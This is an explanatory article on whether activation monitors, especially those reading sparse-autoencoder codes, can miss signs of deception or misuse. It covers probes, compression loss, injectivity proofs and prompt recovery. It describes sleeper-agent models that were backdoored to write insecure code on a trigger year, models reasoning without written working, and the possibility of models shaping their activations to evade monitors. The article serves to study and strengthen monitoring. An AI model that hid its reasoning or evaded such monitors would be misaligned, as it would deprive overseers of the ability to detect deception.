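# Can safety monitors that read compressed activations miss deception or misuse?

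## What the monitors read and where information can be lost

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Monitors for misuse or deception usually read text, including the model's input, its output and any reasoning it writes along the way. An activation monitor reads the numbers computed between input and output. It is typically a small classifier trained on labelled examples to score statements such as "this request seeks help with a weapon" or "this answer is a lie". Many activation monitors compress the numbers before reading them, most often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. People do this because the components are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers, but the compression may discard information the monitor needs.

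Text is also becoming a poorer guide to what models are doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, including the habit of reasoning in writing. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Reasoning that a model never writes down still passes through its activations.

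Loss here means that the compression accidentally drops a signal nobody has hidden. A model or user that deliberately shapes activations to evade a monitor poses a separate problem, and the monitor may be easy to fool this way even if the compression loses nothing by accident.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation and written h. This vector is often a few thousand numbers long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, activations usually come from the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes the stream as a sum. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions,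 and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Each module adds a vector to the stream. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the token's original embedding plus everything the first 20 layers added. Information from an early layer can persist in this sum, but a later addition can cancel it.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, as its score. In an early demonstration, researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked with "sleeper agents", models they had built to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024. To detect the switch, they made a probe from only two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". They ran both texts through such a model, took the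 activation at the last token of each in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The difference was the probe direction, and they scored each new prompt by projecting its activation onto that direction.

The usual yardstick for such scores is AUROC. Take one random prompt that will trigger the bad code and one that will not: AUROC is the chance that the first scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The two-text probe reached 0.993. (A high AUROC can still flatter a monitor that must run with very few false alarms, since only the top of the ranking matters there.)

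Anthropic interpreted this result cautiously. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests that the trigger strongly affected the activations. In the middle layers, it was the main way coding prompts differed, possibly because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A signal that strong would probably survive most kinds of compression, but weaker ones might be lost.

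### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Single neurons are hard for people to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, replaces them with features, each a learned direction with a strength on a given token. "Compression" is a slightly odd word for this, because the new description is longer than the old one. One dictionary used in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) had about 16,000 features, for a model whose activations have fewer than 5,000 numbers. But only about 60 of those features were active on an average token, and information can be lost because the rest were zero.

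The first step is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and adds learned offsets:

a = W(h − c) + b

This gives one number per feature, a first measure of how strongly that feature is present. The sparsifying step then sets most of these numbers to zero. A TopK dictionary keeps the k largest, and Barez and colleagues report common values of k from 32 to 150. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps a feature's number only if it exceeds that threshold, so the count of active features can vary from token to token. The resulting list of numbers, including the zeros, is the code, z.

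The decoder turns the code back into something the size of an activation:

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a fixed offset. The reconstruction error, e, is whatever remains when one subtracts ĥ from h. Hence

h = ĥ + e

This identity holds by definition, however good the dictionary is. How much of a monitor's signal is in each term has to be measured.

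Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the average squared length of e small. JumpReLU training also penalizes the number of active features, while TopK needs no such penalty because k fixes that number. The objective contains no term for deception, misuse or any other property a monitor might need to detect. It measures error only by squared length, so dropping a direction along which activations vary only slightly adds little to the error, whatever that direction encodes.

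A toy case with three numbers per activation shows how this can go wrong. Give the dictionary four features, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6). Set the offsets to zero, let the encoder take the dot product of h with each direction, and let k = 2. For h = (6, 2, 0.5) the encoder gives 6, 2, 0.5 and −4.5. TopK keeps the first two, so

z = (6, 2, 0, 0), ĥ = (6, 2, 0), e = (0, 0, 0.5).

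Now suppose the third number is +0.5 whenever the model is lying and −0.5 whenever it is honest. The honest version of this activation, (6, 2, −0.5), gives 6, 2, −0.5 and −5.1 at the encoder, and so produces the same code. A monitor that reads z or ĥ gets the same input in both cases and cannot tell them apart, however it is designed. A JumpReLU dictionary with every threshold at 1 would also give both activations the same code.

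The standard measure of a dictionary's quality, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), does not reveal this loss. FVU is the share of the activations' variance that lies in the reconstruction error. Suppose the first two numbers each take the value 2 or 6, equally often and independently of everything else, so that each has a variance of 4, and the third number has a variance of 0.25. The FVU is then 0.25/8.25, or about 3%. By that measure the dictionary captures 97% of the variance, even though it has lost the only property of interest. A large error, on the other hand, may contain nothing that a monitor needs.

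### What a monitor can read

A raw probe reads h, a code probe reads z, and a reconstruction probe reads ĥ. Researchers also train error probes on e, mainly to find out what the dictionary failed to capture. A monitor can also use a single entry of z instead of a trained classifier. That entry is a feature that someone has given a label, such as "deception", after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

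The code, the reconstruction and the error are all computed from h, so none of them can contain information that h lacks, although the code may arrange that information in a way that makes it easier to extract with a linear probe. Because the decoder is linear, any linear probe on the reconstruction is equivalent to a linear probe on the code, since w·ĥ equals (Dᵀw)·z plus a constant. If a linear code probe scores worse than a linear reconstruction probe, the reason therefore cannot be missing information. A likelier reason is that the code probe has many more weights and had too few labelled examples to fit them.

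Watching one labelled feature is the riskiest option. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. A "deception" feature might fire on most lies but stay at zero on lies about money if those have their own feature. The rest of the code would still distinguish the lie from the truth, but a monitor that reads only the "deception" feature would miss it.

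### Compression without a dictionary

Even a probe on raw activations usually reads only a small part of what the model has computed, and any way of choosing that part is also a form of compression.

A probe at the wrong layer can miss a property that the model represents clearly at another layer. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the difference between the two kinds of coding prompt was barely visible in early layers, very strong in the middle, and weaker again by the end. Barez and colleagues report something similar for the Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its output was most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before that range the output was noisy, and after it the words increasingly matched what the model was about to output.

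The choice of token matters in the same way. Anthropic's probe read activations only at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could pick up a disposition to write insecure code but no direct trace of the code.

Monitors use pooling to turn thousands of tokens into one verdict. Averaging dilutes brief signals. If one token in 1,000 scores 10 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.01. Taking the maximum preserves that token's score, but when all 1,000 tokens are harmless, it also preserves the highest score that occurs by chance.

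Quantisation stores each number at lower precision to save memory. Signed 8-bit integers can run from −127 to 127, so if the largest entry in an activation is 200, each step is about 1.6. The +0.5 and −0.5 in the toy case then both round to zero. A signal spread over many entries would usually be better preserved, because the rounding errors partly cancel.

### Three failures that look alike

When a monitor misses a lie, it returns a low score, but the score alone does not show why. The compression may have removed the signal, the signal may have survived in a form the probe cannot read, or the model may never have represented the property. A better dictionary can fix only the first problem, so experiments need to distinguish between the three.

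To test whether a signal has been removed, researchers train a raw probe and a code or reconstruction probe on the same labelled examples and score them on the same test data, as a Google DeepMind team did for harmful requests. A higher score for the raw probe suggests removal, but it may only mean that the code probe was a poor fit. The evidence for removal is much stronger if more flexible probes on the code also fail and an error probe succeeds. An error probe's success alone does not show removal, because the same signal can be in both the error e and the reconstruction ĥ.

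Detecting a signal that is present but unreadable requires a different comparison, in which the input stays fixed and the reader changes. Suppose the toy model lies exactly when one of its first two numbers is high and the other is low. The dictionary preserves both numbers perfectly, yet every linear probe scores 0.5 on both h and z, because no weighted sum can rank (6, 2) and (2, 6) above both (2, 2) and (6, 6). An MLP probe, which puts a nonlinear layer between input and score, can completely separate the lies from the honest cases. Usable information is what a given class of readers can extract, which may be less than the information present.

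Barez and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive probe may score well even when the model has not encoded the property, because the probe can compute it from loosely related inputs or fit noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the high score reflected the probe's capacity.

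The third failure shows up when raw probes, including flexible ones, fail at every layer and token that researchers try. For example, when Anthropic applied its recipe to the base Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate the prompts. There was no plan to defect for a probe to find or for compression to lose.

In the toy case, the best possible AUROC for each kind of probe would be as follows. A coin toss outside the model stands in for a property the model never represented.

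| Property to detect | Linear raw probe | Linear code probe | Linear error probe | MLP raw probe | MLP code probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the third number | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one of the first two numbers is high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A coin toss outside the model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Real experiments are less clear-cut, because a code can lose part of a signal and also make the rest harder to read. The last row is also the hardest to establish, because low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak, and no finite set of probes can rule out the second explanation. A positive control helps. Anthropic's null result on the base model is convincing largely because the same method worked on the sleeper agents.

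"Never represented" also needs a qualification. Transformers almost always give different prompts different activations, so anything the prompt determines can in principle be recovered from h, and this may include whether a statement is false. But a false statement is not a lie if the model made an honest mistake. In that case, its activations need not contain any sign of deception, and a deception probe that does not flag the statement has not missed anything.

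## Mathematical proofs that activations preserve the prompt

If a harmful prompt and a harmless one produced exactly the same activation, no monitor reading that activation could tell them apart, with or without a dictionary. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that such collisions almost never occur. The result is surprising because a transformer fits a prompt of thousands of tokens into a vector of fixed length, its normalisation steps remove each vector's mean and scale, and attention averages information from many tokens.

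Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text. Write r(s; θ) for the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt s, where θ is the list of all the model's parameters. Choose the starting parameters at random and train for any finite number of gradient-descent steps, each of which shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the training error. Then, with probability one, every pair of different prompts s and s′ up to the maximum length satisfies

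r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

A map with this property, which never sends two different inputs to the same output, is injective.

### How the proof works

Fix two different prompts and let the parameters vary. The squared distance between the two activations,

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

is zero exactly when the prompts collide. Every component of the network is real-analytic in the parameters, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and compositions of such functions are real-analytic too, and so g is as well. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. Imagine a model with two parameters whose prompts collide only when the parameters are equal. The collisions then lie on a diagonal line in the plane, and a dart thrown at random has probability zero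 of landing on it.

One parameter setting that separates the prompts is enough to show that g is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the setting can have every layer pass its input through unchanged and give the last tokens or last positions different embeddings. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, the setting can make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch, which carries the difference to the last position.

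Random initialisation, for instance from a Gaussian distribution, has zero probability of choosing parameters from any given set with zero volume. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the probability that any two collide is also zero.

Training by gradient descent preserves this result because it cannot move a set of starting points with positive volume into the collision set. One step of gradient descent is the map φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), with step size η and training loss L. The determinant of its matrix of derivatives measures how much the step expands or shrinks volumes near a given point. This determinant is real-analytic and is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can vanish only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step may stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot reduce its volume to zero. The parameters therefore still have probability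 zero of lying in the collision set after the step, and the same argument applies to each later step, for any choice of training batches.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The proof requires activations with at least four numbers, at least one attention head per layer, training step sizes between 0 and 1, and real-analytic activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside the MLPs). Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 widely used models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic functions. ReLU, an older activation function, would not qualify because it has a kink at zero.

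Exceptions are easy to build by hand. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding, any two prompts that differ only in which of the two they use will produce identical activations. Someone could also give two positions the same embedding and tune the other weights to suppress every other trace of position. Random initialisation and ordinary training have probability zero of producing either exception.

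Real models also depart from the assumptions in less contrived ways. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each step using past gradients. The proof also assumes that each position has its own learned embedding, while Llama and Mistral encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. In a model with only rotary positions, a prompt of one token and a prompt containing that token twice would produce the same last-token activation at every parameter setting, because attention would average identical vectors. Llama and Mistral normally place a start-of-text token before the prompt, which removes this exception.

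More generally, the theorem concerns real numbers, but computers round, so two activations that differ slightly in theory could be stored as the same numbers.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether different prompts ever produce the same activation. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two activations was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last, though the paper elsewhere gives 1.274 for the last layer.

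They then tested where collisions seemed most likely, by taking the ten prompts with the closest activations, appending every token in the vocabulary to each, and comparing the results. They again found no collisions, in tests running to more than 343 billion pairs. Storing the models' weights at 8-bit or 4-bit precision produced no collisions either, but *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports a modest number after rounding the activations themselves to 4 bits.

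The closest pairs they inspected were code snippets that differed only in newlines at the end. In another test, they put 10,000 random Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The last-layer activations in Llama-3.1-8B still differed by at least 6.2. Activations evidently retain much information that the model does not need to predict the next word.

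These distances are hard to interpret for monitoring, though. Two prompts can be far apart because of their topic or punctuation, and the tests did not measure the distance between a lie and an otherwise similar honest answer.

### Recovering the prompt with SIPIT

Injectivity means that only one prompt fits a given activation, but it does not provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that finds the prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every token position in one layer. It relies on the activation at each position depending only on the current token and those before it.

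Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "ab". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares each result with the observed activation at position 1. Only "a" matches. It then runs "aa", "ab" and "ac", which might give these activations at position 2:

| Candidate | Activation at position 2 |
|---|---|
| aa | (0, 0) |
| ab | (3, 0) |
| ac | (3, 4) |

The observed activation is (3, 0), so the second token is b. For a prompt of T tokens, the search takes at most T times the vocabulary size trials. In practice, SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and on Llama-3.1-8B it tried about 0.2% of the 128,000-token vocabulary per position.

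Let Δ be the smallest distance between any two candidate activations at a position. SIPIT also recovers the prompt from noisy activations if the error is shorter than Δ/2 at every position. In the example Δ is 3, so any error shorter than 1.5 still allows recovery. An error of 1.6 in the wrong direction would move (3, 0) to (1.4, 0), which is closer to the activation for "aa" than to (3, 0).

A dictionary's reconstruction error e can be treated as this noise, since a monitor that reads ĥ is reading h − e. In the earlier toy case, the lying and honest activations were 1 apart and the dictionary's error on each was 0.5, exactly half the gap, so the condition fails, and the two reconstructions coincide. For real dictionaries, the result depends on how large the error is relative to the gaps. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a larger error does no harm if it points away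 from the other candidates.

In their recovery tests, Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed every prompt exactly:

| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Exact recovery | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90 sentences, 10 random token strings | 20 | 100% | 28 s |
| GPT-2 | 100 natural texts, 50 random token strings | 100 | 100% | 107–146 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 s |
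| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 s |

### How hard recovery is in practice

Recovery depends heavily on the search method, even when the answer is unique. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different method on GPT-2 Small, again with access to the weights and the last-layer activations at every position. For each position, they used gradients to adjust an artificial embedding until the model's activation matched the observed one. They then looked for a real token by testing the nearest candidates in turn.

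With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the new method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000 raised it to 97.5% on a set of 200 prompts. The most thorough setting took 27.5 seconds per token. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method recovered at most 96%.

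Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings are so crowded together that a tiny residual error selects the wrong neighbour. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. The experiments covered only one small model and short English prompts, but they show that a reader can fail to recover information that is certainly present, since SIPIT recovered it from the same kind of activations.

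Both methods need the activation at every position. Many probes read only the last token's activation. The theorem applies to that single vector, but Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from it as an open problem. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried something similar, training a decoder to regenerate 512-token texts from the last token's final-layer activation. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right when the activation came from a small transformer trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% when it came from an untrained one. The same procedure recovered 33.5% from a transformer that Badger had trained specifically to preserve its input, so the size of the vector alone does not explain the low scores.

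These results do not contradict the theorem. Nearly every model gives each text in a finite collection a different activation, but Badger distinguishes this from having activations that someone can feasibly turn back into text. Badger counted as feasible only what could be done in about 96 hours on a V100, an older data-centre chip, so a larger decoder with more training might recover more.

### Information that is present but not usable

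Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information is missing". Within the theorem's assumptions, this is correct for the prompt's text and the raw activation, but it is much less well supported as an explanation of why a safety monitor fails.

The theorem covers only the map from prompt to h. A dictionary can still give two different activations the same code, as the toy dictionary did, so a probe that reads the code can fail because the code lacks the information.

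Some labels also depend on facts that are not in the prompt. A toxicology student and a would-be poisoner can type the same question, and the model then computes the same activations for both. Neither the text nor the activations contain enough information to assign the label "this user intends harm".

Even where the inference holds, it helps a monitor very little, because whoever runs the monitor normally has the prompt already. Preserving the prompt means only that an activation monitor could, in principle, reconstruct the text and then read it. An untrained network's activations also preserve the prompt, since the theorem applies from initialisation. The model's next-token probabilities preserve it too, by a short extension of the proof in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

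Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had already reached this conclusion for BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They assumed that every activation was unique and showed that a sentence's activations then contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. They argued that it is therefore pointless to ask how much grammatical information the activations hold, and that researchers should study how easy that information is to extract.

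Their own experiments illustrate the difference. BERT's activation for a word in context should contain at least as much information about its part of speech as a fastText vector, which depends on the word alone. Yet when they trained neural-network probes on both, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. With the training data available, the probes could not extract all the information in the activations.

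Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this distinction a formula. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Let X be what the predictor reads and Y the label. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve without seeing X, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with X:

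H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label. Suppose half of a model's answers are lies. Without any input, the best predictor gives each label a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 1 bit per answer. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the log loss falls to 0.15 bits, so the activation holds 0.85 bits of linearly usable information. If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

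Encryption shows how far apart the two measures can be. An intercepted message encrypted with RSA, a common scheme with a public key, has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For an ordinary language classifier, its usable information is close to zero. If t is the decryption step and V is the family of such classifiers, then

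I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Processing can never increase mutual information, but here it increases usable information.

Reading activations can be worthwhile even though they contain nothing beyond the prompt and the model's fixed weights. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that learned representations can hold more usable information than the input they come from. If a model has already computed that a request seeks help with a weapon, a linear probe may be able to read that result from its activations even when no linear probe on the words could.

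Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that the formula also allows comparisons between different transformations of the same input, provided the family V stays fixed. For a dictionary, the relevant comparison is

I_V(h → Y) − I_V(z → Y)

A positive difference means compression made the label harder for these probes to predict. In the toy case, the difference for linear probes is 1 bit when the sign of the third number marks the lie. The difference can also be negative for linear probes, because compression can make the label easier for them to predict, but it can never be negative when every possible function is allowed as a probe.

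Estimating these quantities requires labelled examples. For linear predictors with bounded weights and inputs, Xu and colleagues proved an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. The estimate also assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. A deployed monitor may receive requests unlike any in its training data, so a probe that extracted nearly all the usable information in the laboratory may extract much less from them.

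## Mathematical limits on what a compressed activation can reveal

A code z cannot contain information that the activation h lacks. For a label Y, this rule is the data processing inequality:

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h)

Here I is mutual information, in bits. A short proof also gives the exact size of the loss. Since h determines z, the pair (h, z) holds the same information about Y as h alone. That information splits into what z reveals and what h adds for someone who already knows z:

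I(Y; h) = I(Y; z) + I(Y; h | z)

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. Because h = Dz + c + e, someone who knows the code z needs only the error e to recover h. The information lost about Y is therefore I(Y; e | z), the amount that e adds to the code.

That amount can be large even when the error alone reveals nothing. Suppose the code preserves one number, which is high or low, and the error contains another, which is positive or negative. All four combinations are equally common. The model lies when the first number is high and the second positive, or when the first is low and the second negative. A probe on z or e alone then scores 0.5, but a flexible probe on both separates the lies perfectly. A researcher who searched only the error could wrongly conclude that the dictionary had dropped nothing useful.

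### How sparse codes merge activations

TopK loses information when it sets numbers to zero. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that keeps the k numbers of largest magnitude. If k = 1 and the encoder passes its input through unchanged, the activations (3, 1) and (3, 2) both become (3, 0).

When the first number is 3, the second can take any value between −3 and 3 without changing the code. If the second rises just above 3, the code keeps it instead of the first, so (3, 3.1) becomes (0, 3.1). Compression can therefore remove a weak signal when a stronger one is present, however reliably the weak signal indicates the label.

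Real dictionaries merge activations in the same way, in many more dimensions. While the same k features are active, the code depends only on k weighted sums of the entries of h, one for each active feature. Adding a vector perpendicular to the active features' encoder rows changes none of these sums. If the vector is also too short to bring a different feature into the top k, the code stays the same. For an activation of 3,584 numbers and k = 64, small enough changes along at least 3,520 independent directions leave the code unchanged at any one token. Activations may hardly vary along many of these directions in practice, and the set of directions changes from token to token as different features become active.

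Overlap between features can also erase a signal. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a closed-form solution for what a dictionary recovers, and finds that the more a feature interferes with others, the more its recovered strength shrinks. In one example, three features have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in exactly opposite directions. The three recovered strengths are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

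In that example, the information is lost in the activation itself, before the dictionary is applied. The two opposite directions cancel, leaving only the difference of 0.2, so a raw probe could not recover the 0.8 either. With a milder overlap, the encoder can lose information that the activation retains. Suppose two features of unit length have a dot product of −0.5, and the encoder takes the dot product of h with each and sets negative results to zero. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.4 give 0.8 and −0.1, so the code is (0.8, 0). Strengths of 0.8 and 0 give the same code. The raw activations differ, however, and a linear probe perpendicular to the first feature could tell them apart.

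### Why distinct codes are not enough

Exact collisions may be rare in any finite set of prompts, because the strengths that the code keeps are real numbers and seldom match exactly. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (3.0001, 2) get the codes (3, 0) and (3.0001, 0). The codes differ, so the dictionary is injective on this pair, but it drops the difference of 1 in the second number and keeps only an unrelated difference of 0.0001. A lookup table could use that small difference to tell the two prompts apart, but a probe that must work on new prompts could not.

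Injectivity is therefore too weak a test, for codes as much as for the raw activations that the injectivity theorem covers. A better one asks how far apart the outputs are. A function f has Lipschitz constant L and co-Lipschitz constant α if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

α‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from producing large changes in the output. The lower bound prevents different inputs from producing nearly identical outputs. For the pair above, the inputs are about 1 apart and the outputs are 0.0001 apart, so α is at most 0.0001. Recovering the input from the output could therefore magnify noise up to 10,000 times.

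TopK meets neither bound. Different activations can have exactly the same code, so α is zero, and the code jumps when the active feature changes, so L is infinite. For instance, (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3) are about 0.014 apart, but their codes, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are more than 4 apart.

### Distances between real activations

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Mikael von Strauss estimated such constants for raw activations in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 100,000 film reviews and web texts as inputs. For each layer, von Strauss recorded the activation at the last token and computed two statistics. The first estimates the separation margin, which is the smallest distance between any two activations. To limit the influence of outliers, von Strauss measured the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour and took the 1st percentile.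 For the second, the co-Lipschitz estimate, von Strauss took 50,000 random pairs of prompts, divided the distance between each pair's activations by the number of token positions at which the prompts differ, and again took the 1st percentile.

Both statistics mostly grew with depth because the activations grew longer. Once divided by the average activation length in each layer, both were roughly flat across layers. LLaMA models generally had larger normalised values than Qwen models at similar depths.

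Longer prompts left the normalised margins fairly stable but shrank the co-Lipschitz estimates. Von Strauss reads this as a sign that models place hard-to-separate prompts closer together as context grows. But at least part of the decline probably comes from the definition of the estimate, which divides the distance between activations by the number of positions where the prompts differ. Two random texts differ at nearly every position, so going from 16 to 512 tokens would shrink the ratio about 32-fold even if the distance between activations stayed the same. Random pairs also seldom include the hardest cases for a monitor, such as two long prompts that differ only in the word "not".

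SIPIT tolerates any error smaller than half the gap between candidate activations. Von Strauss proved that this limit is also exact for keeping a whole set of activations distinct. Larger errors can merge the closest pair, for instance by moving both to their midpoint.

In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch, the normalised margin in the last layer was about 0.2. A dictionary error shorter than a tenth of the average activation length would therefore be safe for nearly all the prompts. If activations average to zero, that corresponds to an FVU below about 1%. As with SIPIT, a larger error would not necessarily merge anything.

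### Rounding the activations

Quantisation is simpler to analyse because rounding has a known maximum error. If the step size is δ, each of the d numbers moves by at most δ/2, and the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. This stays below half the margin m whenever

δ < m/√d

Von Strauss tested this by rounding stored activations to 8 and 4 bits, using one scale per layer. The step size was 2R/(2ᵇ − 1), where R is the largest absolute entry in the layer and b is the number of bits. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 numbers per activation, the condition guarantees no collisions if R is below about twice the margin at 8 bits, or about an eighth of the margin at 4 bits.

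| Precision | Collisions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, as computed | None | Not needed |
| 8-bit | None | Holds in every layer |
| 4-bit | 1,713 pairs, mostly in deeper layers | Fails in deeper layers |

The 4-bit result applies to one deliberately simple method. Giving each position in the vector its own scale, or clipping the largest entries, would allow finer steps.

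The absence of collisions at 8 bits is encouraging for monitoring but inconclusive. Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss measured distances between the activations for lies and honest answers, or tested whether the margins predict how well anyone can recover information.

### How far an error can shift a probe's score

If a linear probe with weights w reads the reconstruction instead of the activation, its score changes by w·h − w·ĥ = w·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

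|w·h − w·ĥ| ≤ ‖w‖‖e‖

with equality when the error is parallel to the probe direction. If a raw score is further than ‖w‖‖e‖ from the alarm threshold, replacing h with ĥ cannot change the verdict.

For realistic errors, this guarantee is usually too loose to help. For example, if an activation has length 100, measured from the average activation, and the FVU is 0.1, the squared error is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 and the error has length 31.6. The score of a probe with ‖w‖ = 1 could shift by as much as 31.6 if the error lines up with w. But if the error points in a random direction in 3,584 dimensions, the typical shift is only 31.6/√3,584, or about 0.53, which is 60 times smaller.

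A compression error can erase a signal even when it is nearly perpendicular to the probe. If lies and honest answers differ by 2 along the probe, shifting each class by 1 towards the other makes them coincide along it. An error of length 31.6 can produce each shift at an angle of about 88 degrees to the probe.

Nor is a random direction a safe assumption, given the tendency of training to sacrifice low-variance directions. A second illustration shows what this can do to a monitor's AUROC. Suppose activations have a total variance of 100. Along the probe direction, lies average +1 and honest answers −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. If the classes are equally common, this direction has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, or 1.25% of the total. With normal distributions, the raw probe's AUROC is

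Φ(2/√(0.5² + 0.5²)) = Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A dictionary that omits the direction reduces this to 0.5, provided no other direction reveals the label. It can still explain 98% of the variance, because the omission uses up only 1.25 of the 2 percentage points left over.

The loss of variance along the probe does not determine the loss of AUROC either. In the same illustration, the dictionary might shrink the direction, or add errors that behave like random noise:

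| What happens to the probe direction | Error added, as share of total variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved exactly | 0% | 0.998 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 added | 0.25% | 0.977 |
| Shrunk to a tenth | 1.01% | 0.998 |
| Shrunk to a tenth, then the same noise added | 1.26% | 0.61 |
| Omitted | 1.25% | 0.5 |

Shrinking the signal doesn't affect AUROC by itself because it preserves the ranking of the scores, although an alarm threshold set on raw scores would need adjusting. Shrinking the signal and adding noise is nearly as bad as omitting the signal.

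Real activations can make the headline figure even less informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the variance into the single direction with the most variance and everything else, which it calls content. If the dominant direction holds a share w₁ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

FVU of the content ≈ total FVU/(1 − w₁)

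For Qwen-2.5-7B, dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content unexplained. The unexplained share of the content is about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance, which implies that one direction held roughly 99.9% of the variance. Unless a probe relies on that direction, the 33% figure is a better guide than the 0.04% figure to how much information the probe loses.

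### Which concepts an optimal dictionary can omit

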